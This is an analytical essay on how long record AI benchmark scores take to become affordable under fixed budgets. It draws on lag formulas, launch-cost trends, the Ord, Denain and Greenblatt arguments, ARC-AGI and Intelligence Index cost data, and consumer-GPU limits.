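The earlier formula for the lag under a fixed ceiling can be written with a continuous rate of decline, δ. A score that costs C₀ per question at launch costs C₀ × e^(−δt) after t years, so it falls to the ceiling c after this many years:

L = ln(C₀ ÷ c) ÷ δ

A price that falls k-fold a year has δ = ln k, so a 13-fold yearly decline means δ is about 2.56.

Now suppose launch costs grow at a continuous rate γ, so a record set T years from now costs C₀ × e^(γT). Its lag is

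L(T) = (ln(C₀ ÷ c) + γT) ÷ δ

Every year that passes adds γ/δ years to the lag for new records. A record set at time T becomes affordable at T + L(T), so a year of progress at the frontier takes 1 + γ/δ years to reach buyers under the ceiling. Affordable capability therefore advances at this fraction of the frontier's speed:

1 ÷ (1 + γ/δ)

In both cases below, the ceiling is 10 cents per question and the first record costs $1. In case A, launch costs triple and prices fall 13-fold each year. In case B, launch costs rise 18-fold and prices fall 5-fold each year.

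| Record set in | Case A: launch cost | Case A: lag | Case B: launch cost | Case B: lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | $1 | 11 months | $1 | 17 months |
| Year 1 | $3 | 16 months | $18 | 39 months |
| Year 2 | $9 | 21 months | $324 | 60 months |

In case A, the lag grows by about 5 months a year, and affordable capability advances at 70% of the frontier's speed. In case B, the lag grows by about 21.5 months a year, and affordable capability advances at 36% of the frontier's speed. Both cases are only illustrations, because they combine rates from different benchmarks. The growth rates of 3- and 18-fold are the ends of a range for three benchmarks, while the 13-fold decline comes from another set of five.

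If δ is constant, the lag lengthens whenever launch costs rise, however fast prices fall. A faster decline only makes it lengthen more slowly. To keep the lag from lengthening, the decline would have to keep accelerating. In case A, the record set in year 1 would have the same 11-month wait as its predecessor only if its price fell 44-fold a year instead of 13-fold.

In this situation, lags that have ended are a poor guide to the next one. On the day of the $9 record in case A, the most recent lag to end lasted less than 15 months, but the new record's lag will be 21 months. The lag can also appear suddenly. If the cost of a new record starts at 1 cent and triples each year, a buyer with 10 cents can afford every record on its first day for about two years, and then has to wait.

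Both rates have to refer to the same kind of cost. Zhu's main index falls at a log rate of 0.51 a year. Using that as δ when launch costs triple each year would make the lag grow by 26 months a year. That result would be meaningless, because the index measures the price per token, while the launch cost is per question and also rises when answers get longer.

If the ceiling for "low cost" is set at 1/n of the launch cost, the lag is ln(n) ÷ δ, whatever the launch cost. A study that uses such a relative ceiling therefore can't detect a lag that is lengthening because launch costs are rising.

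### If the decline slows with age

With the slowdown that Roodman and Bye found, the lag grows each year by γ divided by δ, using the value of δ when the price crosses the ceiling rather than its average up to then.

The table repeats case A with the same slowdown as in the earlier calculation, from 75-fold a year to 4.7-fold over a score's first two years:

| Record set in | Launch cost ÷ ceiling | Lag at a constant 13-fold a year | Lag if the decline slows with age |
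|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 10 | 11 months | 7 months |
| Year 1 | 30 | 16 months | 11 months |
| Year 2 | 90 | 21 months | 16 months |
| Year 3 | 270 | 26 months | 22 months |
| Year 4 | 810 | 31 months | 30 months |
| Year 5 | 2,430 | 36 months | 39 months |

The lag is shorter at first than under the constant rate, but its growth accelerates from 4 months a year at the start to 8.5 by the end. Affordable capability then advances at only 58% of the frontier's speed, compared with 70% under the constant rate. An analyst with data from only the early years would see short lags that grow slowly and could easily miss the later acceleration.

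### How fast launch costs have grown

The best evidence on launch costs is from *The Price of Progress*, which found that record scores on GPQA Diamond, AIME and SWE-bench Verified became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year. Records became more expensive even as the price of any given score fell, because each new record took so much more inference than the last. In the study's hypothetical example, prices fall tenfold but the next improvement takes 100 times as much inference, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

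With those numbers γ equals δ, so the lag grows by a year every year. The two rates are connected. If prices fell 20-fold instead and the next record still took 100 times as much inference, launch costs would rise only fivefold, and the lag would grow by about six months a year. Faster price declines therefore shorten the wait for each score and hold down the cost of the next record.

The range of 3- to 18-fold is wide and based on few models. The study has seven record-setting models on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other two benchmarks, so a single unusually expensive model could change the rate a lot. On at least one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, the rise is also specific to the frontier. The average cost of running that benchmark across all the models in the study stayed roughly constant, although some models cost thousands of dollars to run.

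Launch costs kept rising in 2026, at least among Anthropic's top models. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Claude Fable 5 at 60 on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, at $3.25 per task. GPT-5.5 scored five points lower and cost $0.99, less than a third as much. Fable 5.1 later cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 cost about twice as much as Fable 5.1 on version 5 of the Index. Multiplying the two increases gives a 2.4-fold rise between June 9 and November 9, or roughly eightfold a year.

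That is within the range from *The Price of Progress*, but it is a crude estimate because it combines two versions of the Index with different tasks and covers only one company's models, at their highest effort setting. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out within days of Artificial Analysis's first measurement of Fable 5.1. On version 5 of the Index, Astra scored seven points higher for less than half the cost, so the cost of the top score can also fall when a different company takes the lead.

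Using the cost of the record run for every lower threshold also overstates launch costs, because the same model can reach those thresholds more cheaply at a lower effort setting.

Astra's score of 57 allows a rough check of the formula. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a score that costs $6.24 per task at launch should take 8.6 months to fall to $1. If the decline slows with age, it should take 5.5 months. GPT-6.2 Sol reached that score for about 94 cents within eleven weeks. This is only one case, and the same company made both models, but it shows how far an individual score can differ from the average.

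Fable 5.2's score of 65 starts at a much higher price, $26.54 per task. By the same two calculations, that price would fall to $1 in February 2028 and late September 2027, respectively. If it falls as quickly as Astra's did, it will reach $1 much sooner.

### Ord's argument that running costs are a lasting burden

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, has argued in several essays that the growing cost of running AI models will limit what people can do with them. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but Ord wrote in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) that the costs of longer reasoning "can't be made up in volume".

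In that essay, Ord estimated how much of the benefit of reasoning comes from writing longer answers. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed it was built from. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the reasoning model scored up to 34 points higher. Ord used the trend in its scores to estimate that it would have scored only 6 points higher with answers as short as the older model's. The other 28 points came from answers up to 30 times as long. By the same method, longer answers accounted for 63% of the gain on GPQA Diamond and 92% on a mock version of AIME.

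Developers could try to avoid these costs by giving models more reinforcement learning (RL) instead of letting them write more. In RL, a model practices on problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Using OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning models, Ord found in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that raising an AIME score from about 20% to 80% took 100 times as much inference. He estimated that the same gain from RL alone would take 10,000 times as much training compute.

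Such increases added little to the total cost at first because reinforcement learning used only a tiny share of the training budget. Ord thinks that stage is almost over. xAI indicated in July 2025 that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training. From there, each further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the whole training budget several times. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, an academic version of the essay, Ord concludes that most further gains from this approach will require orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens, which will make every use more expensive.

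Ord's most direct evidence on cost comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord examines the hourly cost, which is the cost of a task at the model's time horizon divided by the hours a person would need for it. If a model does a two-hour task for $10, its hourly cost is $5.

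METR published a chart showing how each model's time horizon grows as spending per task increases. From this chart, Ord read two hourly costs for each model. The first is the lowest hourly cost at any point on the curve, which he calls the sweet spot. The second is the hourly cost near the top of the curve, where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the time horizon by only 1%.

At the sweet spot, hourly costs ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3. A human software engineer cost $120. The models cost far more when pushed to their limits:

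| Model | Task length | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | start of its final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | about $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 |

For GPT-5, these figures imply a cost of about $10 for the shorter task and $240 for the longer one, or 24 times as much for a task less than three times as long. Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord called moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He expected the longest tasks on METR's trend to be impractically expensive when models first managed them, so that users would face an additional wait for prices to fall (the affordability lag).

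Ord himself pointed out weaknesses in this evidence. The chart covers few models, and he didn't plot hourly cost against release date. METR had also apparently estimated the cost of OpenAI's newer models from that of o1, which was expensive, so the newer models' true costs may be several times lower. These models have the highest hourly costs on the chart, so correcting the estimates would weaken the trend.

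### Denain's reply

Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI agreed with Ord that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, and that harder tasks often need more steps, so the first models to solve them will be expensive to run. He disagreed that the expense will last. Every model in Ord's analysis of the METR data was at or near the frontier at release, so the analysis shows what new abilities cost at launch but not how quickly they get cheaper afterward.

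In Denain's example, the first AI that can perfectly replicate the web interface of a complicated economic model does it for $50,000. If the price fell tenfold each year, the top of his 5- to 10-fold range, it would be $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

He was also skeptical of the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's horizontal axis, so Ord had to infer the scale, and the chart had only a few data points. Better training methods could also change the returns. Denain cites a comparison in which a newer reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of an older one, though the comparison used far less compute than OpenAI does.

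Ord's highest figure for o3 is $350 an hour, almost three times the human engineer's $120. If o3's cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year, it would match the engineer's in six to eight months. Even if Ord's costs are right, that is a short wait for anyone who would otherwise hire an engineer.

Denain's reply doesn't settle whether the wait gets longer. Suppose one new ability launches at $50,000, and the most advanced new ability a year later launches at $150,000. If prices fall tenfold each year, the first takes two years to reach $500 and the second takes almost two and a half. Each expense is temporary, as Denain argues, but buyers on a fixed budget would always be waiting for some ability, and they would wait longer for each new one if launch prices kept rising.

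### Larger tasks or more spending on the same task

Launch costs can rise because models do larger tasks or because tasks of the same size cost more to run. Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* that only the second should count as inference scaling. A person also charges more for a longer job. If a model does a one-hour task for $4 this year and a four-hour task for $16 next year, the cost per task quadruples, but at $120 an hour for human labor, both tasks cost about 3% of what a person would charge.

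Greenblatt expects a model's costs to grow roughly in line with task length, as a person's do, up to a point beyond which extra spending helps less and less. A better model can move this point to longer tasks, which raises the time horizon without raising the cost relative to human labor, so this kind of progress can happen repeatedly. Progress that depends on spending an ever larger share of the human cost must eventually stop, because hiring a person becomes cheaper. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, but he illustrated the argument with invented data.

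Redwood Research also did a more detailed analysis using METR's real data. It estimated the cost of each run as the number of tokens used times the model's list price, then looked at successful runs on tasks close to the model's time horizon. Recent frontier models completed such tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost, and this share hadn't risen as the models improved.

Ord calculated much higher costs because he used the spending limit at which a model reaches a given time horizon, instead of what the model spent on tasks of that length. Occasional successes on much longer tasks also raise the time horizon, and the limit has to be high enough to pay for them. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but it needed a limit of more than $10 per task before its time horizon reached that range. Dividing the limit by the time horizon therefore makes an hour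 of work look far more expensive than it was.

The 3% figure is probably too low because it leaves out failures. A model fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon, so if failures cost as much as successes, the cost per completed task is about 6% of the human cost. Models may also succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap for their length. Either problem could hide a large upward trend only if it had worsened over time. This analysis is stronger evidence than Ord's chart on whether hourly costs are rising, because it covers more models and uses the tokens they actually consumed.

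But METR's tasks come with clear instructions. In many jobs, much of the work is finding out what needs to be done, and a model that lacks the context may spend heavily on wrong approaches. Its costs could then grow faster than the length of the task.

A 2026 METR study shows how hard it can be to estimate the human side of the comparison. The study used a long-running public effort to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, METR interviewed two of the main contributors and estimated that each further 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. METR described the estimate as very uncertain, partly because contributors had worked mostly on ideas that failed. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the record. By METR's estimate, the same amount spent on human work would have produced a gain of about 4%. AI agents had made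 only small contributions to the effort by then.

Larger tasks can't explain the rise in launch costs on benchmarks with fixed questions. GPQA Diamond's questions stay the same size as the record rises from 50% to 90%, although a higher score requires solving harder ones. The costs are often still tiny compared with the cost of human labor. Claude Fable 5 averaged 21.6 cents per AIME problem, about 1% of the $20 that Erol and colleagues assumed for a human expert. OpenAI's o3 was an extreme case. At its high setting in late 2024, it cost about $3,000 per task on the original ARC-AGI colored-grid puzzles, enough to pay for 25 hours of an engineer's time at $120 an hour.

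### How the three views fit together

Splitting the launch cost into two factors makes it possible to put all three arguments into the lag formula:

launch cost = human cost of the task × the model's cost as a share of human cost

The growth rate γ is then the sum of the growth rates of the two factors. Under a fixed dollar ceiling, growth in either factor lengthens the lag. If the ceiling is instead a share of the human cost, it rises with the size of the task, so only growth in the ratio of the model's cost to the human cost lengthens the lag.

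*METR Time Horizons* puts the recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The table uses that figure, a price decline of 13-fold a year, and a hypothetical tripling of the model's share of human cost:

| What happens to new records each year | Growth of the lag under a fixed dollar ceiling | Growth of the lag under a ceiling tied to human cost |
|---|---|---|
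| Tasks get 10 times longer, at the same share of human cost | 10.8 months a year | none |
| Tasks stay the same size, at 3 times the share | 5.1 months a year | 5.1 months a year |
| Tasks get 10 times longer, at 3 times the share | 15.9 months a year | 5.1 months a year |

Greenblatt's view corresponds to the first row and Ord's concern to the third. They use nearly the same test. Ord wrote that if task length and cost both tripled each year, AI would stay equally competitive with people, so he and Greenblatt disagree mainly about what the data show. Denain's argument is about δ. If prices fall faster, every number in the table shrinks, but the positive ones stay above zero.

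The first row shows why Greenblatt can be right about the METR data while the wait gets longer for many people. A company that would otherwise pay an engineer can afford to spend more on a larger task, because it saves more. A student or small charity with $20 a month can't, because their budget stays the same however large the task is. The fixed ceiling is the right one for them, and their lag may be growing by most of a year every year.

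That figure assumes that long agent tasks get cheaper as fast as the exam questions and games in Epoch AI's data, which nobody has established. If a capable agent has a minimum size, as Denain suspects, the price of agent work will fall more slowly and the lag will grow faster.

Launch costs also can't rise forever, because eventually nobody will pay for the next record. If they leveled off and prices kept falling at the same rate, the lag would stop growing because the frontier would have slowed to the pace of cheap models. That pace is 70% of the frontier's earlier speed in case A and 36% in case B. It could be slower still if cheap models improve mainly by distilling expensive ones, because they would then have less to learn from.

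## The best scores available under fixed budgets

The lag formula predicts how long a buyer on a fixed budget will wait, while benchmark records show what scores such a buyer could get. For each budget, an analyst plots the best score any model had reached within it by each date, then compares that line with the frontier score. People with little to spend are keeping up if the low-budget lines rise as fast as the frontier, and falling behind if the lines go flat.

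### Scores under a price limit in 2024 and 2025

*The Price of Progress* plots the best scores available under fixed budgets for GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and a mock version of AIME, up to November 2025. On GPQA Diamond, scores under low budgets rose more slowly than the frontier and then leveled off. The budget made fairly little difference on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. On AIME, for example, a $0.10 model matched the score a $1.00 model had reached about three months earlier.

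Each limit covers one run through the whole benchmark, so the budget per question is small. A $0.10 limit allows about 0.05 cents for each of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions. At 50 cents per million output tokens, that pays for roughly 1,000 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning. The mock AIME has only a few dozen questions, so the same $0.10 pays for several times as many tokens on each.

The three-month gap is between two low budgets, so it doesn't show how far either was behind the frontier. It is also surprisingly short. At the 11.7-fold yearly decline that the same study measured for AIME, a tenfold drop in price takes about 11 months. Both figures can be right, because scores rise in jumps. One good cheap model can raise the best score available for $0.10 to what was available for $1.00 a few months earlier, so three months is a poor guide to the typical wait, which may be much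 longer.

### Progress at constant cost

The study also measures the effect of spending with a pair of regressions. One estimates how fast scores rise over time:

logit(score) = α + β × time + error

The other adds the cost of running the benchmark:

logit(score) = α + β′ × time + γ′ × log(cost of run) + error

Here β is the yearly rate of progress among all models, regardless of cost, and β′ is the rate among models that cost the same to run. If β′ is much lower than β, much of the apparent progress came with higher spending.

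The study fits these equations to several groups of models. Record models had the highest score on the benchmark when they came out. Best-value models were on the price-performance frontier. The rates below are in logits per year:

| Benchmark | Record models, any cost | Best-value models, any cost | Best-value models, constant cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
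| AIME | 2.50 | 2.60 | 2.20 |

The study mainly compares record models at any cost with best-value models at constant cost. The record models advanced 48% faster on GPQA Diamond, 12% faster on SWE-bench Verified and 14% faster on AIME. From a GPQA Diamond score of 50%, the record models' rate of 1.00 leads to 73% after a year, and the best-value models' rate of 0.68 leads to 66%.

This comparison changes both the group of models and the treatment of cost. Using only best-value models keeps the group the same. Holding cost constant then lowers the rate by almost half on GPQA Diamond, by 19% on SWE-bench Verified and by 15% on AIME. The drop is still largest on GPQA Diamond, so that result doesn't depend on mixing the two groups.

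There are too few record models to show reliably how holding cost constant affects the rate, with only seven on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other benchmarks. Among them, holding cost constant makes no difference to the rate on GPQA Diamond and raises it on AIME from 2.50 to 3.30. The AIME increase is probably because later records also tended to cost more, so the regression can't separate the effects of time and cost with so few models. Taken literally, it would mean that spending more lowers the score.

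The uncertainty also differs a lot between benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, the difference between 1.00 and 0.68 is more than three times its standard error, if the two estimates are independent. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, the difference is smaller than its standard error. The data for those two benchmarks are consistent both with no effect of cost and with an effect as large as the one on GPQA Diamond.

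Low-budget scores on GPQA Diamond probably didn't stay flat for long after November 2025. In Epoch AI's 2026 data, GPT-5.6 Luna reached 75% at $0.0004 per question, or about 8 cents for the whole benchmark. At the end of July 2026, a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash that costs $0.28 per million output tokens scored 91%.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

*The Price of Progress* suggests that AIME and SWE-bench Verified benefited more from reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run. But reinforcement learning often raises costs by training models to write longer answers. In Ord's comparison of two Claude models, longer answers accounted for more of the gain on AIME than on GPQA Diamond. If that pattern held generally, a tight budget should have lowered scores more on AIME than on GPQA Diamond.

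The amount of knowledge each benchmark requires may be a better explanation. GPQA Diamond tests doctoral-level science, and a small model can't store as many facts as a large one. AIME problems require little knowledge beyond school mathematics, so a small model can do well on them if it has learned to reason.

The 2026 update to DeepSeek V4 Flash fits this explanation. DeepSeek kept the model's size, architecture and token prices the same as in April. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the model's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, rose 17 points to 79%, while its accuracy on a test of factual knowledge stayed at 37%. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, shows a similar pattern. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) found that the model matched the larger Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index at 26% lower cost but knew fewer facts, as expected from its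 smaller size.

If this is right, the wait for an affordable model should be longest for abilities that depend on broad knowledge. The evidence is indirect, though, and the updated DeepSeek model's 91% on GPQA Diamond shows that even a model with 13 billion active parameters can eventually do very well on that benchmark.

### What a task budget bought in mid-2026

Artificial Analysis began publishing a cost per task for every model on June 16, 2026, with version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index. Its articles from the following weeks, especially Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), make it possible to list the best score under several budgets:

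| Date | Up to $0.10 per task | Up to $0.50 | Up to $1 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 16 | 44 (DeepSeek V4 Pro, $0.04) | 44 (same model) | 55 (GPT-5.5, $0.99) | 60 (Claude Fable 5, $3.25) |
| July 17 | 44 (same model) | 54 (Grok 4.5, $0.31) | 57 (Kimi K3, $0.94) | 60 (Claude Fable 5, $2.75) |
| July 31 | 51 (GPT-5.6 Luna, about $0.04) | 54 (same model) | 57 (same model) | 61 (Claude Opus 5, $2.03) |

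The table covers only models whose score and cost both appear in the articles, so the best score available under a given budget may have been slightly higher than the one shown. Luna's cost is calculated by applying OpenAI's 80% price cut of July 31 to the $0.21 per task that Artificial Analysis measured in mid-July.

In just over six weeks, the best available score rose seven points on a budget of 10 cents per task, ten points at 50 cents, two points at $1, and one point with no spending limit. The best score at each budget therefore moved closer to the best score with no limit. At 10 cents, the gap shrank from 16 points to 10.

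Part of that narrowing depends on whether Fable 5 is counted, since it was unavailable on June 16. Artificial Analysis named Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 56, as the best model available that day. With Opus 4.8 as the starting point, the gap shrank only from 12 points to 10. The period is also very short, and all of the gain at 10 cents came on its last day, when OpenAI cut Luna's price and DeepSeek released a new version of V4 Flash that scored 50 for even less.

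DeepSeek V4 Flash shows progress at a fixed price more clearly. The April version scored 40 on the Index, and the July version scored 50 at the same token prices while using 12% fewer output tokens.

### Checking a 56-fold price drop

In an August 2026 post for CatalystNeuro, Benjamin Dichter calculated that the cost of a fixed level of capability fell from $1.22 per task in February to $0.022 by August 19, a 56-fold drop in under six months. His group was using a model to check whether each of about 10,000 scientific papers had reused a shared dataset. In August, one pass through the papers cost a little over $100. At March prices, a pass with an equally capable model would have cost several thousand dollars.

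Artificial Analysis's own figures support the August price. After the July 31 price cut, Luna cost about 4.2 cents per task. The new DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 50, one point below Luna, and cost about 60% less, or roughly 1.7 cents per task. Dichter's figure of 2.2 cents is somewhat higher. Artificial Analysis changed its cost method on July 30, which slightly raised its estimates and may explain part of the difference.

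The February price is harder to check because Artificial Analysis published the cost of running the whole Index but not yet the cost per task. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported a cost of $2,486 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $2,304 for GPT-5.2, the two leading models at the time. The later Opus 4.8 cost over $4,000, according to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk about Artificial Analysis's data. Opus 4.8 cost $1.78 per task, so if cost per task rises in proportion to the cost of the whole Index, a task cost around $1.10 with Opus 4.6 and $1.00 with GPT-5.2. Both estimates are close to Dichter's $1.22, even though the tests in the Index had changed in between.

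The capability levels also match. DeepSeek V4 Flash scores 50 on this scale, and the best models of February can't have scored much higher, because GPT-5.4 was the first model to score 51, in March.

The 56-fold drop therefore looks real, but extrapolating it would be a mistake. Over a full year, the same rate would divide the price by more than 3,000, while Dichter's estimate for the previous year is about 30-fold. A large part of the drop happened on July 31, when Luna's price cut and DeepSeek's release together lowered the cost of a score around 50 from $0.21 to less than $0.02. The talk summarized by Conffab gives a range of 10- to 100-fold within 6 to 18 months, and Dichter's example is near the fast end of that range.

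Later changes to the Index make it hard to continue this series. Version 4.1.1 replaced version 4.1 on August 6, and Opus 5 scores 63.1 in Dichter's figures from the new version, instead of 61. On September 9, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a cost of $3.26 per task for GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting. The same setting costs $6.24 per task on version 5. Version 5 covers only the newest models, so Globaia, a site that charts AI progress since 2023, stopped using the Index. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* page partly solves this problem by tracking the cost per task at fixed levels of a separate scale, the Progress Index, which combines results from many of the firm's tests.

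### A lag on ARC-AGI-1

The original ARC-AGI puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, provide an older record of both score and cost. On December 20, 2024, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, announced that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7%, compared with 5% for GPT-4o earlier that year. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) puts the cost at $26 per task, with 6 samples each. With 1,024 samples each, o3 scored 87.5% at $4,560 per task. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task to solve the same kind of puzzle.

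Google's Gemini 3 Pro came next in the record, scoring 75% for 49 cents per task on November 18, 2025, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). The lag for a score of at least 75% at no more than $1 per task was therefore 11 months.

Under a $10 ceiling, the lag was at most 11 months. It was shorter if a system built by Jeremy Berman or Eric Pang passed 75% for less than $10 before Gemini 3 Pro came out. Their systems used commercial models to write and improve solutions to the puzzles.

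The threshold has to be 75% rather than o3's exact score of 75.7%. Gemini 3 Pro fell 0.7 points short of that score, which is less than one puzzle on a test of 100. Requiring the exact score would mean waiting for another model and reporting a longer lag.

#### Which models count

The start date is also debatable, because nobody could buy the model that set the record. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) found that it scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort. At high effort, it answered too few puzzles for a valid score. OpenAI indicated that the record-setting preview used more compute per question than the released model could. If only models on sale count, the wait between the first 75% score and an affordable one was much shorter, and possibly zero.

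The lag depends on which systems an analyst counts, and including specialized ones could remove it altogether. When ARC Prize announced the o3 result, it also reported that a large ensemble of low-compute entries to its programming competition could score 81% on another set of private puzzles. Those programs solve only ARC puzzles, so they are of little use to someone who wants a cheap general model.

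#### An uncertain launch cost

The $26 per task is an estimate, because OpenAI never set a price for the preview. ARC Prize multiplies the 33.5 million tokens the model used on 100 puzzles by $80 per million, the price of the later o3-pro. Until December 2025, it used o1-pro's higher price, which gave about $200 per task. At that price, the 87.5% score came to around $30,000 per task, as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported. *The Price of Progress* uses about $3,000 for the same score.

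The estimated fall in price depends heavily on which launch cost is used. A drop from $26 to 49 cents in 11 months is about 77-fold a year, while a drop from $200 is over 700-fold a year. The lag is 11 months either way, because both launch costs are above the ceiling. A lag under a fixed ceiling can therefore be more reliable than the price trend calculated from the same two models.

The higher score took longer to become cheap. A preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think matched o3's 87.5% on the same day in November 2025, at a cost that the *Addendum* presumes to be about $44 per task. That was roughly a hundredth of o3's cost but still more than four times the $10 ceiling. After 11 months, the score was still not available under that ceiling.

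Someone using only ARC Prize's public leaderboard could miss this lag. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, so it excludes the 87.5% run of o3, which cost $456,000. Without that run, a score of 87.5% would seem to have been first reached in November 2025, 11 months later than it was.

### How a record becomes expensive

ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind of puzzles, shows how steeply cost can rise with score at a single time. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe three results from late 2025:

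| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, the winning competition entry | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's refinement program | 54% | $31 |

NVARC's score is from a different private set of puzzles, so it is only roughly comparable with the others. The two Gemini results use the same underlying model. The startup Poetiq wrote a program that has the model propose a solution, check it and try again, many times if necessary. This added 23 points but multiplied the cost by 38, so the improvement was not available on a $1 budget.

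Chollet and colleagues expect developers to build general versions of such programs into their own models. Something similar may have happened soon after Poetiq's result, which ARC Prize verified on December 5, 2025, according to IntuitionLabs. Two months later, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 69.2% without any outside program, as *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports. A refinement system based on GPT-5.2 scored only 3.7 points higher than Opus 4.6 but cost about 11 times as much per task.

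The same techniques can make a lower score cheap. Poetiq reported that a system based on an open-weight model scored more than 40% on ARC-AGI-1 for less than a cent per task, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. The released version of o3 got about the same score at low effort.

### Lags for scores from 2026

The Intelligence Index provides several lags for 2026, as long as each one stays within a single version:

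| Score | First model to reach it | Ceiling per task | First model under the ceiling | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51, version 4.1 | GPT-5.4, March | $0.10 | GPT-5.6 Luna, July 31 | almost 5 months |
| 60, version 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, June 9 | $1 | none by August 6 | open, at least 8 weeks |
| 57, version 5 | GPT-6 Astra, September 3 | $1 | GPT-6.2 Sol, by November 17 | at most 11 weeks |
| 65, version 5 | Claude Fable 5.2, November 9 | $1 | none by December 5 | open, at least 26 days |

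The lag for a score of 51 ended because of a price cut to an existing model, Luna. Luna had reached that score on July 9, but it cost $0.21 per task, which was over the ceiling. With a ceiling of $0.25, the lag would have ended three weeks earlier.

The lag for a score of 60 also nearly ended. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 at $1.04 per task, one point below the threshold and four cents above the price ceiling. Artificial Analysis then replaced version 4.1, and Sol's score rose to 60.9 on the new version. The lag on version 4.1 will have no end date unless someone runs newer models on the old tests.

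These lags can't establish a trend, because they use different cost ceilings and a score of 57 on version 5 isn't comparable with 75% on ARC-AGI-1. But the lag formula correctly predicts that the lag on ARC-AGI-1 (11 months) would be longer than the lag for GPT-6 Astra's score (11 weeks), because o3's 75.7% cost $26 per task at launch and Astra's 57 cost $6.24.

Fable 5.2's score of 65 starts at $26.54, almost exactly where o3's did. If its price also takes 11 months to fall below $1, buyers with that budget will get the score in early October 2027.

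## The lag to models that run on one consumer graphics card

Some people would rather buy a computer that can run a model than pay a company for every answer. For them, a model is affordable if it runs on a graphics card they can buy. Only open-weight models can qualify, because nobody can download the others.

Epoch AI measured this lag in August 2025, in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*. It used Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card that costs less than $2,500, and found that models small enough for one card were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier:

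| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LMArena | 12.4 months |

LMArena is a website that rates models using votes from people who compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. The other three measures overlap because the Intelligence Index included both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro at the time.

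### What fits on a card

A graphics card can run a model at full speed only if everything the model needs fits in the card's memory:

memory needed = parameters + cache + software overhead

The cache holds the model's record of the text it has processed so far. Epoch AI assumed that users compress the parameters to about four bits each. At that size, a model with 27 billion parameters needs 13.6 gibibytes (GiB) for its parameters, 6.6 GiB for a cache of 8,000 tokens and 2 GiB for overhead. The total of 22.2 GiB just fits on the RTX 4090, the previous top gaming card. The RTX 5090 has 29.8 GiB, which raises the limit to about 40 billion parameters.

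Reasoning models often need a larger cache, which would be about 15 GiB for those that write 20,000 tokens per answer. By the same arithmetic, the RTX 5090 could then hold only about 25 billion parameters, too few for several models in the study. Users can shrink the cache, or keep part of a larger model in the computer's ordinary memory if they accept slower answers.

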